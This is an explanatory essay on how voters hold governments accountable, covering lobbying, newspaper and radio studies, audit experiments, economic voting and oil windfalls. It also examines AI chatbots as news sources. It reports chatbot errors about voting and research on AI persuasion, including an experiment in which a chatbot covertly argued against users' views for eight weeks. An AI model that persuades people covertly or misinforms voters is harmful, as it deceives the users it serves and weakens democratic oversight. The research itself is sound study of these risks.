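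Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that this pattern is common. He studied the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, a technical subject that few voters follow. Politicians had little to gain from mastering it and relied on managers' expertise, so organized managers usually got the rules they wanted. When voters start paying attention to an issue, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and lobbying is less effective. On this view, money is a weak substitute for public inattention. In 1988 the insurers spent about $60 million, which was enough to defeat most of their opponents' proposals but not to stop people caring about their premiums.

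Voters can become inattentive again after the vote. The insurers' lawyers went to the California Supreme Court the day after the election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shadows of a California 'Insurance Crisis' Yet to Come*. The law survived, and Consumer Watchdog says insurers eventually paid $1.2 billion in refunds. But drivers depended on regulators, courts and campaigners to enforce it, in proceedings that most drivers would never follow.

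### Do ordinary voters have any influence?

Better cues would be of little use if politicians ignored ordinary citizens altogether. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with surveys of what people wanted. Once they accounted for the views of affluent citizens and organized interest groups, the average citizen's views seemed to have almost no effect on which proposals became policy.

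But affluent and average citizens usually wanted the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of these proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

The political scientist Peter Enns has a more technical objection, which he discussed with Andrew Gelman in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026). Gilens's earlier research focused on policies on which rich and poor disagreed, and Enns argues that this choice made the result misleading.

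An example that one reader posted under the discussion illustrates the problem. Suppose politicians give rich and poor equal weight. A policy that 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich support has a 50 percent chance of passing, and so does one with those percentages reversed. A researcher who looks only at these two policies will conclude that the views of the poor make no difference. If the researcher adds a policy that 20 percent of both groups support and another that 80 percent of both support, he will see that politicians do respond to the poor.

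Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. Enns's own results show that proposals were more likely to pass when affluent people liked them more than poorer people did, though Enns doesn't think this amounts to an advantage. The surveys also provide little evidence about the truly rich, since their affluent group covers roughly the top fifth of incomes. Average citizens now seem to have some influence, though probably less than the rich. That is much better for accountability than having none, because voters with some influence can gain more by paying attention.

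### Cues on AI policy

A voter who knows nothing about AI could still ask who would pay for a law and how much they are spending to stop it. If AI companies spend heavily against a candidate, as some did in the 2026 midterms, they presumably expect her to cost them money. A voter could ask a chatbot who opposes her and get an answer in seconds, though it might be wrong. But the usual cues can easily fail, as they did with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

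Party affiliation gave voters little guidance on the bill. A Democrat wrote it, a legislature with a large Democratic majority passed it, Nancy Pelosi, a prominent Democrat, opposed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Voters also had no party line to follow in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove limits on state AI laws from a budget bill. The parties may eventually take clear sides on AI, which would give voters a simple cue, but many voters would probably use it to decide what to think rather than whom to reward.

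Companies' public statements were confusing too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate in 2023 to require licenses for the most capable AI models, but the company opposed SB 1047, saying such rules should come from the federal government. That may have been its honest view. A company may also call for regulation because it wants weak rules instead of strict ones, or rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A general call for regulation is a poor cue because a company can make one without giving anything up. Support for a particular bill that is about to pass and would reduce the company's own profits is a much better cue.

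Experts disagreed as well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, also eminent, opposed it. Voters who can't judge the arguments can still notice when a statement goes against the speaker's own interest. Suppose a company's expert calls a safe system safe 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 80 percent of the time. A voter who starts out 50 percent confident that the system is safe should become only 54 percent confident after hearing "safe", but should drop to 20 percent after hearing "unsafe".

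Gradual loss of control to AI is harder to judge from such cues than the price of insurance. Insurers knew what a 20 percent rate cut would cost them, and drivers knew that they wanted to pay less. A company that sells software to a benefits office knows what a restriction would cost it, but it may not know whether the staff are losing the ability to decide claims themselves. Voters could learn from its opposition how much money is at stake, but not how much human judgment is. A union that campaigned against the software might be defending its members' jobs and be satisfied if they stayed on to approve decisions they no longer understood.

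## From local newspapers to AI answers: who tells voters what their government did?

California's drivers could use the insurers' position as a cue only because journalists and advertisements had told them about it. Voters learn most of what they know about their government from other people, and for a long time those were usually reporters. Some voters now get this information through an AI intermediary, meaning a chatbot, AI search summary or AI-curated feed that stands between them and the original reporting. Studies of newspapers and radio provide fairly good evidence of how news contributes to accountability, so they are a good starting point for judging how this change could affect it.

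### Districts that newspapers neglect

A newspaper's effect on its readers is hard to measure because people who already care about politics buy more newspapers. Snyder and Strömberg avoid this problem in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2008; final version 2010) by using the mismatch between newspaper markets and congressional districts. Newspapers sell mostly around their home cities, while politicians and judges draw districts for different reasons. Editors have good reason to cover a representative whose district contains nearly all of their readers, but less reason when their readers are spread evenly over ten districts and each representative interests only a tenth of them.

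Snyder and Strömberg use the word congruence for the fit between newspaper markets and districts. For the part of a district that lies in a given county, it is the sum, over all newspapers sold there, of

(the newspaper's share of sales in the county) × (the share of its readers who live in the district)

In northwest Missouri, 93 percent of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers lived in the local district, compared with 18 percent of the Kansas City Star's. A county that bought the two papers in equal numbers would have a congruence of about 0.56.

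A typical newspaper printed about 100 articles a year about a representative, and about 50 more if all of its readers lived in the district than if almost none did. Voters learned from this coverage. Only 31 percent of Americans surveyed could name a House candidate in their district, but people were 28 percentage points more likely to do so where newspaper markets matched districts most closely than where they matched least. That gap is about as large as the one between people with a grade-school education and people with some college.

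People in places where newspaper markets closely matched congressional districts knew no more than others about their senators or about which party controlled Congress, so they were probably not just more interested in politics. The effect was also about the same when new district boundaries gave a county a different representative while its newspapers stayed the same. How closely television markets matched districts had no detectable effect on whether people could name a candidate.

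Representatives behaved differently when local newspapers covered them. Those from the most congruent districts, where newspaper markets best matched district boundaries, testified at congressional hearings 46 percent more often than those from the least congruent, usually to ask for something for their district. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records was also about 25 percent smaller in the most congruent districts. More congruent counties received up to 10 percent more federal money per person, but this estimate is the least certain because it fell to between 3 and 5 percent when Snyder and Strömberg looked only at changes in district boundaries.

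On average, incumbents did about one point better where newspapers covered them more, perhaps because coverage made their names familiar and did much less for their challengers. The news seems to have disciplined representatives mainly by changing what they did before the election, but it could also hurt them at the polls. Jack Brooks of Texas, who had served in Congress for 42 years, represented a highly congruent district and testified at hearings 14 times in 1994. That year the Houston Chronicle heavily covered his vote for a crime bill that banned assault weapons, which was unpopular in his district, and he lost his seat.

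### Audits and local radio in Brazil

A more direct test is to reveal how well politicians have performed and see whether voters react. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how mayors had spent federal money in municipalities chosen by lottery. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compared 168 municipalities where the audit reports came out before the October 2004 election with 205 where they came out afterwards. All had a first-term mayor eligible for re-election. Because of the lottery, corruption was about equally common in both groups, but only voters in the first group could read about it before they voted.

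Some of the reports were easy to campaign on. In one town in Bahia, the government had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and the contractor had given the mayor an apartment. In Viçosa, Alagoas, the challenger showed the auditors' findings on a large screen in the city center and won by 200 votes.

Audits before the election reduced mayors' chances of re-election by an average of 3.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. But the direction of the effect depended on what the auditors found. Among mayors audited before the election, 53 percent won another term if the auditors found no corruption, and only about 20 percent did if they found three violations. Among mayors audited later, about 40 percent won, regardless of what the auditors found. Voters seem to have expected some corruption, so they rewarded mayors who were cleaner than expected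 and punished those who were worse.

In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, each additional violation cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points. That estimate excludes 11 municipalities with more than five violations. When they are included, the estimate is about half as large and no longer statistically significant, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

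Local radio made the reaction stronger. Where auditors found three violations, publishing them before the election cut the mayor's chances of reelection by about 16 percentage points in a town with one local AM station, but by only about 4 points in a town with none. Where auditors found no violations, publishing that result raised the mayor's chances by 17 points in a town with a station. These estimates are imprecise, and radio stations were not randomly assigned to towns. Ferraz and Finan found a similar pattern after adjusting for literacy, income and population density, but towns with stations could differ in other ways.

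In *Publicizing Malfeasance*, Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020) better isolated the effect of local media by comparing neighboring parts of Mexican cities, some of which could not receive a station's signal because of hills or the limited strength of its antenna. When auditors had reported before an election that a municipality had misused money meant for the poor, each additional local radio or television station reduced the vote share of the worst offenders' parties by up to 1 percentage point and raised that of parties with clean records by up to 0.6 points. Since voters in the average precinct could receive 18 local stations, the total effect could be large. Additional stations based outside the municipality had no such effect, and where 20 or more of them competed for the audience, the effect of local stations was no longer statistically significant.

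### Why leaflets changed so few votes

Results like these have led campaign groups and foreign donors to pay for programs that tell voters about their politicians' records. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of such programs in Metaketa I, a coordinated set of six field experiments in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. In the two months before an election, research teams gave randomly chosen voters a leaflet, text message or video about the incumbent. The teams told voters in Benin about legislators' work in parliament, and voters in Brazil whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts. They fixed their main analysis in advance and promised to publish the results whatever they were.

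Voters had a lot to learn, because their beliefs about incumbents' performance were almost unrelated to the actual record. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who received better news than they expected and people who received worse. Good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 points and bad news raised it by 0.4 points, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

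The pooled experiments, with about 24,000 people, had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the vote of about 5 percentage points. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, but the results make it unlikely that bad news reduced incumbents' support by more than about 3 points. The information also did not change what people thought of politicians' honesty and effort, so it seems to have stopped influencing voters well before election day.

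Several explanations could reconcile this with the findings from radio. Dunning and colleagues had already separated good news from bad, so the two did not cancel out, as they may have in the Brazilian audits, where the average effect was also close to zero. Publication bias may explain some of the difference, since journals have traditionally preferred studies that find an effect. The way the information reached people is the most useful clue. Somebody who reads a leaflet at home does not know whether her neighbors have seen it. Everyone in town may hear a radio report, talk about it and expect others to act on it, and the mayor's rivals can build a campaign around it.

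Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, in *Mass Political Information on Social Media* (2024), tested this explanation in 128 Mexican municipalities during the 2018 elections. A Mexican nonprofit bought Facebook advertisements that told people how much irregular spending auditors had found in their municipality. Each municipality was randomly assigned to have zero, 20 or 80 percent of its electorate targeted.

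Where auditors had found little or nothing wrong, the incumbent party gained 2 to 3 points in targeted neighborhoods if the advertising campaign covered 20 percent of the municipality, and 7 to 8 points if it covered 80 percent. In the high-coverage municipalities, the party gained almost as much in untargeted neighborhoods. The gains were larger where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends with one another.

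Conversation probably accounted for much of the 7-point gain. Only about 15 percent of targeted adults watched even three seconds of an advertisement, so almost half of those viewers would have had to switch their votes for the advertisements alone to produce that gain.

All figures in the table are in percentage points. Those from Ferraz and Finan are changes in the chance of re-election, while the others are changes in the incumbent's vote share.

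| Study | How voters got the information | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and Finan | Published audits, in towns with one local radio station | +17 | −16 (three violations) |
| Larreguy and colleagues | Published audits, for each additional local station | Up to +0.6 | Up to −1 |
| Dunning and colleagues | Private leaflets, text messages and videos | +0.6 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
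| Enríquez and colleagues | Facebook advertisements aimed at 20 or 80 percent of voters | +2 to 3, or +7 to 8 | No significant loss |

The Facebook experiment is strong evidence that reaching more people at once makes good news more effective. It is much weaker evidence about punishment, because parties with bad records did not lose significantly. *Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter* (Arias, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) still describes the evidence on information campaigns as mixed. The clearest cases of voters punishing bad performance come from local broadcasting, which people already follow and politicians have to respond to.

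This matters for AI because chatbots answer people privately. Two neighbors who ask about their mayor may get different answers, and neither knows what the other has read. A chatbot could therefore reach as many people as a radio station but have an effect on elections closer to that of a leaflet.

### Fewer visits to the people who do the reporting

Weekly use of AI chatbots for news has risen from 7 to 10 percent worldwide, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, which summarizes the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026. Only 4 percent regularly click through to the original sources. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 21 percent of U.S. adults said before the 2026 midterms that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

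AI intermediaries could weaken accountability by reducing original reporting, by omitting or distorting what reporters find, or by persuading voters. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a chatbot that repeats every article accurately could still put the newspaper out of business.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (July 2025). They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 percent of visits to results pages without an AI summary, but in 8 percent of visits to pages with one. On pages with a summary, they clicked on a link inside it in 1 percent of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole gap, since Google shows them more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

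The Reuters Institute reported in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* (January 2026) that Google search had sent about a third fewer visitors to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. This probably overstates the trend, because the US presidential election made interest in news unusually high in November 2024. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of AI from other possible causes of the decline.

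Suppose a local newspaper with seven reporters gets 45 percent of its visitors from search and loses a third of those search visitors. Its audience shrinks by 15 percent. If its income falls by the same proportion, it can no longer afford one of the reporters. The editor may well cut the one who covers council meetings, since few people read those stories, even though they matter most for accountability.

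It would be hard for a chatbot to replace the missing reporter. If benefits staff at the council have stopped questioning their software's decisions, somebody has to interview them, request the records and notice how rarely they overrule the software. If nobody does, a voter who asks a chatbot about the benefits office may get a fluent summary of the council's press releases.

The Mexican results raise another concern, which is that a global chatbot could draw attention away from local news. Stations from outside the municipality competed with local ones for people's attention, and local stations did less for accountability where there were many outside stations. Unlike a distant radio station, though, a chatbot can answer questions about the user's own town.

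### Wrong answers and missing ones

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports the largest test of how accurately chatbots pass on the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. The sourcing was seriously faulty in 31 percent of the answers, some of which credited a claim to an article that did not contain it. Another measure, accuracy, showed major problems in 20 percent, including outdated information. A smaller BBC study from February 2025 had found significant problems in 51 percent of answers.

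Some of these errors would affect whom voters blame. One answer named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after Friedrich Merz had taken over. A voter who relied on it could hold Scholz responsible for what Merz's government had done.

The broadcasters have an interest in showing that chatbots are unreliable, and current models are much better than those they tested. But a more recent test suggests that chatbots still make mistakes. NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, November 2026). In October 2026, 14 percent of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive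 because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

Wrong information about voting can stop people from casting a ballot, which weakens accountability even if they have judged the government correctly. The NPR figures are weak evidence of whether chatbots describe a government's record accurately, because a question about a minister's performance, unlike one about a polling place, has no single correct answer.

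Omissions are harder to count than errors, and they could do more damage. The earlier voter with no favorite removes 84 percent of bad incumbents and 16 percent of good ones. If one AI answer in five reverses the record and he believes it, he removes 70 percent of bad incumbents and 30 percent of good ones. If the answers are always accurate but leave out half of the unfavorable results, and he assumes there is nothing bad to report when they are silent, he removes only 42 percent of bad incumbents and 8 percent of good ones. These figures are invented, but they show why a fact-checker who looks only for false statements could miss the larger problem.

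Even an unbiased chatbot can leave an audit unmentioned, because it mostly answers the question it gets, and a voter who has never heard of the audit won't ask about it. Newspapers and radio stations supply what Downs called "free" information, which reaches people without their asking. Snyder and Strömberg expected the early internet to hold more information about local politics, but they similarly doubted that most people would look for it.

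The Decoder also reports that 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them. It is hard to say whether that share is too high or too low, because accuracy varies so much by product and question. But users can correct for an unreliable source only if they know which answers to doubt, and they rarely click through to the original article, which is the simplest way to check.

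### Persuasion by conversation

A chatbot can also change people's opinions by arguing with them, whether or not its facts are right. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

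*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, found that chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with factual claims. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A government that wanted to avoid blame could use such a chatbot to give voters plausible excuses faster than reporters could check them.

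Hidden persuasion would be more worrying than open persuasion if it worked, because people might notice an open attempt and stop the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

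This is fairly reassuring about hidden persuasion. If a fifth of voters used a chatbot that moved each group of users by 1 point, the electorate would move by 0.2 points, enough to decide only the closest elections. Open persuasion reaching the same share of voters would move it by about 4 points. But a campaign would have to persuade voters to start such a conversation, whereas researchers can recruit people for one, and some of the effect would probably fade by election day.

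Both figures concern opinions on a policy. Changing someone's vote may be harder, since voters weigh many issues and often have a party they like. But persuading voters to excuse an incumbent may be easier than changing their political views, particularly when they know little about what happened. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Cheaper information for voters who want it

AI can also make voters better informed. A person who wants to know how her representative voted on a housing bill can ask for a plain-language explanation, then ask what an unfamiliar term means and who opposed the bill. Without AI, she might have spent an evening on this or given up. AI could help most with offices that get little coverage. Political Science Now's *How Local News Shapes Local Politics* describes Americans' knowledge of their state legislators as dismally low, so even an imperfect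 answer may leave many voters better informed than they are now.

The best evidence on voter knowledge comes from Britain. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimated that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, they asked some participants to research political issues with a chatbot and others with ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and improved by about the same amount.

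This result should temper concern about the error rates that broadcasters found. An answer can contain a mistake and still leave its reader better informed, and ordinary search results contain mistakes too. But the researchers told participants to look into political issues, so the trials can't show how many people would do so unprompted. This limitation matters because rationally ignorant voters may not ask a question even when it takes only a minute. Easy access to answers will probably help people who are already curious much more than those who are not.

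AI may do more for accountability by helping reporters than by answering voters' questions, because reporters can also inform people who never asked. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, runs Digital Democracy, a searchable database of hearings, votes and campaign donations in the state legislature. It uses AI to suggest stories to its journalists. Its reporters have used these records to show how legislators kill bills by not voting on them, which leaves voters with no record of who was opposed. A small newsroom could hardly have watched every hearing to find this out.

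Software could also make slow harms easier to see. It could compare twenty years of council minutes or benefit decisions and show that officials now reject far fewer of their computer system's recommendations than they once did. A reporter would still have to find out why. The newsroom would also need enough income to pay the reporter, and records that the government had kept and was willing to release.

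### Do AI answers change whom voters punish?

No study has yet measured whether AI intermediaries make voters more or less likely to punish incumbents for bad performance. Researchers have separately measured clicks, errors, knowledge and opinions, but none of these can substitute for measuring votes. In the leaflet experiments, for example, people who received accurate information about their politicians voted much as they would have without it.

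Brazil's audits suggest a way to test whether chatbots help voters hold mayors accountable. Researchers could choose municipalities where auditors were about to publish their findings and, in a random half of them, promote a chatbot that could answer questions about the audit. If it helped, clean mayors would gain more votes and corrupt mayors would lose more in those municipalities than in the others. A second experiment could pay for a local reporter instead, to see which does more per dollar. Neither experiment would measure the effect of gradually losing newsrooms, which might take ten years to affect an election.

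Such a study would have to be large, because Metaketa I could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 5 votes in every 100, and hidden persuasion moved opinions by only 1 point in eight weeks. Researchers could compare official results across many municipalities, as Enríquez and colleagues did, which would at least include neighbors who never used the chatbot but heard about the audit from someone who had.

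## Economic growth as a reward for incumbents: oil windfalls, automation and AI

Voters can tell without a reporter or chatbot whether work is easy to find and whether their pay keeps up with prices. Economic voting, which means rewarding governments for good economic times and punishing them for bad ones, is the best-documented kind of retrospective voting. If AI makes a country richer, voters may therefore reward the governments that adopt it fastest, even while gradually losing influence over those governments.

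### What growth is worth to an incumbent

The simplest election forecasts combine a president's popularity with economic growth, as in *The political economy model presidential forecast for 2024*. The economist Ray Fair, who published his first vote equation in 1978, uses no polls at all. In the version in PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation*, the economy changes the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote for US president by

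0.673 × G + 0.792 × Z − 0.721 × P

G is the annual rate of growth per person in the first three quarters of the election year. Z is the number of quarters, out of the 15 before the election, in which growth per person exceeded an annual rate of 3.2 percent. P is inflation over those 15 quarters. Other terms adjust for factors such as whether the president is running again and how long the president's party has held the White House.

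Fair's final forecast for 2024 gave the Democrats 49.5 percent, and they got 49.3. Growth had helped them about as much as inflation had hurt them. The forecast was unusually close for an equation with a standard error of about 3 points.

Suppose AI raises average annual growth per person from 1.5 to 3.5 percent for a whole term. Growth varies from quarter to quarter, so a few quarters would have been strong without AI, and some would be weak even with it. If the quarterly rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, AI raises the expected number of strong quarters from 3.7 to 8.2.

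| Change in the economy | Effect on the incumbent party's vote share, in points |
|---|---|
| Growth in the election year is 2 points higher | +1.3 |
| The term has 4.5 more strong quarters | +3.6 |
| Both | +4.9 |
| Inflation is 2 points higher throughout the term | −1.4 |

Another grievance would have to be large to cancel this gain. Suppose one voter in ten cares deeply about losing influence to AI, and half of them would otherwise support the incumbent. About a quarter of those supporters would have to switch sides to cancel the election-year gain of 1.3 points, and nearly all of them would have to switch to cancel the full 4.9 points. That is a lot to expect when the economy was still the top issue in the 2026 midterms.

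These figures are only a rough guide, because Fair's equation is based on a small number of elections, none of which followed a boom caused by AI. In earlier booms, jobs and wages usually grew along with output. If AI raises output without raising jobs and wages, growth may win incumbents fewer votes.

### The national economy and one's own finances

In 1981, the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' views of the national economy predicted their votes better than changes in their own finances did. Local conditions also matter, partly because people use them to judge the national economy. *State level forecasts for the 2024 US presidential election* cites Park and Reeves (2020), who found that rising local unemployment reduced the incumbent party's vote by making people think worse of the national economy.

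If voters look mainly at the national economy, a translator who loses half her clients to AI might still vote for the government because the economy is booming. Such voters would be less selfish than Fiorina assumed, but their personal losses from AI would also be less likely to affect how they vote.

Much of the growth linked to AI so far has come from building it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. The net contribution was smaller because the United States imported much of the equipment. A new data center is also not evidence that AI has made anyone else more productive. Such investment counts fully toward growth in Fair's equation but adds little to most people's pay. Kramer's older study found that votes depended most on real income, so if growth goes mostly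 to shareholders, the incumbent's gain could be well below the table's figures.

### Oil prices and lucky governors

Oil is the closest precedent for growth that needs few workers, because an oil field can bring in a lot of money while employing few people. No governor controls the world oil price, so a sensible voter would give a governor little credit for an oil boom.

Wolfers (2002), in *Are Voters Rational?*, found that voters in American states compare their state's economy with the nation's, so they do not simply credit a governor for a national boom. But voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect governors when the oil price rose and remove them when it fell. *Oil prices may make US voters swing* (Leigh and Wolfers, 2002) reports that in manufacturing states, where expensive oil hurt industry, governors were more likely to lose when the price rose.

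The same problem affects national leaders. Leigh (2015), in *Weather, sharks and the world economy*, reports that each extra point of world economic growth raised a leader's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, while an extra point of national growth relative to the world's raised it by only 3. If AI added two points to growth everywhere, leaders' chances of re-election would rise by about 14 percentage points, whatever they had done about AI. If only one country gained the two points, its leader's chance would rise by only about 6. Leigh's journal article, *Does the world economy swing national elections?*, found that voters in richer and better-educated countries were more likely to reward competence.

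Other evidence suggests that voters sometimes discount luck. Ebeid and Rodden (2006), in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, expected the economy to affect governors' votes only where state policy could plausibly affect the economy. A summary with the same title contrasts a farm state, whose income depends on weather and world markets, with an industrial state, whose governor can try to attract investment. Ashworth and colleagues count this among several studies that found no effect of outside shocks on incumbents. Where such shocks do affect votes, voters may still be acting rationally, since an oil boom, like a hurricane, might show them how good their governor is.

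Given the findings on oil and world growth, incumbents would still probably get some undeserved credit for an AI boom. That credit would be temporary, because a government that wins votes from a boom can lose them when the boom ends.

### What Brazilian mayors did with extra money

Brazil offers better evidence because money reached its municipalities under rules that mayors could not change. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) studied federal transfers, which jump when a municipality's population passes certain thresholds, by comparing municipalities just above and just below each threshold. A 10 percent increase in transfers raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 percentage points. It also raised the share of municipalities where auditors found serious corruption by 7.3 percentage points, and reduced the share of rival candidates with a college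 degree by 2.7 percentage points.

Brollo and colleagues explain these results with a model in which voters see public services but not what the mayor steals. In the model, services equal

competence × (budget − theft)

With a budget of 10 million, a mayor who steals 1 million provides 10 percent less in services than an honest mayor of the same ability. With a budget of 20 million, the same theft reduces services by only 5 percent, so the mayor looks less incompetent and is less likely to lose the election. The larger budget makes the theft harder to detect even though voters in this model know how large the budget is and reason correctly.

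The same logic could apply to growth from AI. A government with rapidly growing revenue could waste more of it, or let officials lose the ability to check their software, while public services kept improving.

Studies of oil money give a more complicated picture than studies of federal transfers. *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* (Monteiro and Ferraz, 2011) examines municipalities' income from the royalties that oil companies pay, most of them on offshore wells. A municipality's share depends mainly on where it lies on the coast. Total payments to municipalities rose from R$167 million in 1997 to R$4.7 billion in 2008, adjusted for inflation. A one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points in the 2000 election, but made no difference in 2004 or 2008.

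Mayors had used the royalties mostly to hire more public employees, with no significant improvement in education or health care. Monteiro and Ferraz think few voters knew in 2000 how much oil money had arrived, so people took the new jobs as a sign of an able mayor. In their account, voters later learned about the money, saw that services had not improved, and stopped rewarding the mayor for the jobs. By 2008, re-election was also harder for mayors in places with local media. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels) similarly found that oil money raised reported spending much more than it improved people's lives.

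A newer study, *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026), conflicts with the earlier finding about learning, because it did not find that the effect of royalties on re-election faded over time. It followed 939 coastal municipalities through four elections from 2000 to 2012 and measured the strength of local institutions by how much tax a municipality collected relative to its economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in royalties increased the chance of re-election by 6.5 percentage points where tax collection was one standard deviation below average, but had no significant effect where it was one standard deviation above. In the municipalities with weaker institutions, mayors spent more on administration and on their campaigns, and turnout rose.

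The two oil studies cover much of the same boom, so their conclusions about whether voters everywhere caught on cannot both be right. But both found places where oil money gave incumbents no lasting advantage, and in both, other institutions, such as local media or effective tax offices, seem to have helped prevent one. *Punished but Not Defeated?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that after a shock in 2014 reduced oil royalties, mayors in municipalities that depended on them lost votes but still won re-election, because so many new challengers entered and divided the opposition.

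### Governments that need their citizens less

Oil money can also weaken accountability by making governments depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue. They argue that states extended political rights partly because they needed their citizens. A ruler with oil money needs less tax revenue, and citizens who pay no tax have less reason to watch how the government spends. The ruler can also use the money to keep powerful families and the army loyal.

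Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce a government's dependence on its citizens more than oil does, because it could replace soldiers, police and clerks as well as taxpayers. Even an oil-rich dictator needs people to run his security forces, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not face that risk.

The oil half of this comparison is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most earlier studies compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, had very different histories long before either drilled for oil. In a 2008 draft, they tracked each country over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and damage to democracy.

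*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed their data, which go back to 1800, and found that they might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s gained control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. Lall reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with a different method of handling missing data. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) found that of 36 countries whose oil production declined for at least ten years, 33 were more democratic ten years after the peak.

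Oil has therefore probably helped autocrats stay in power, at least since about 1980. This is much weaker evidence about established democracies. Norway became rich from oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Bhavnani and colleagues cite the political scientist Terry Karl's explanation that Norway already had capable institutions and enough other wealth not to need the revenue badly.

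Norway's experience with oil is a good reason to doubt that rich democracies would decline simply because AI brought in money. It is a less convincing reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because Norwegians still do nearly all of Norway's work and pay a great deal of tax. Oil replaced some of the state's other revenue, but the comparison would be closer if AI had also replaced the state's teachers, soldiers and clerks.

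Andersen and Ross's explanation also suggests that it matters who receives the profits from AI. If private companies keep them, the government may come to depend on those companies. If the government collects most of the profits, it can share them with citizens, but it will also have the kind of independent income that seems to have protected rulers in oil states.

### Who gains when workers lose to machines

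Growth from AI would not protect incumbents if enough people lost their jobs to AI and blamed the government. The best evidence so far for such a backlash concerns industrial robots. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a misleading measure of her exposure, because robots may already have pushed her out of a factory and into a shop. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs someone with her background would have held before robots were introduced, then combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly her country adopted robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as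 hostility to immigrants.

Robots may also have affected the 2016 US presidential election. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump gained more support in areas more exposed to robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not grown in the years before the election. But Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have decided them.

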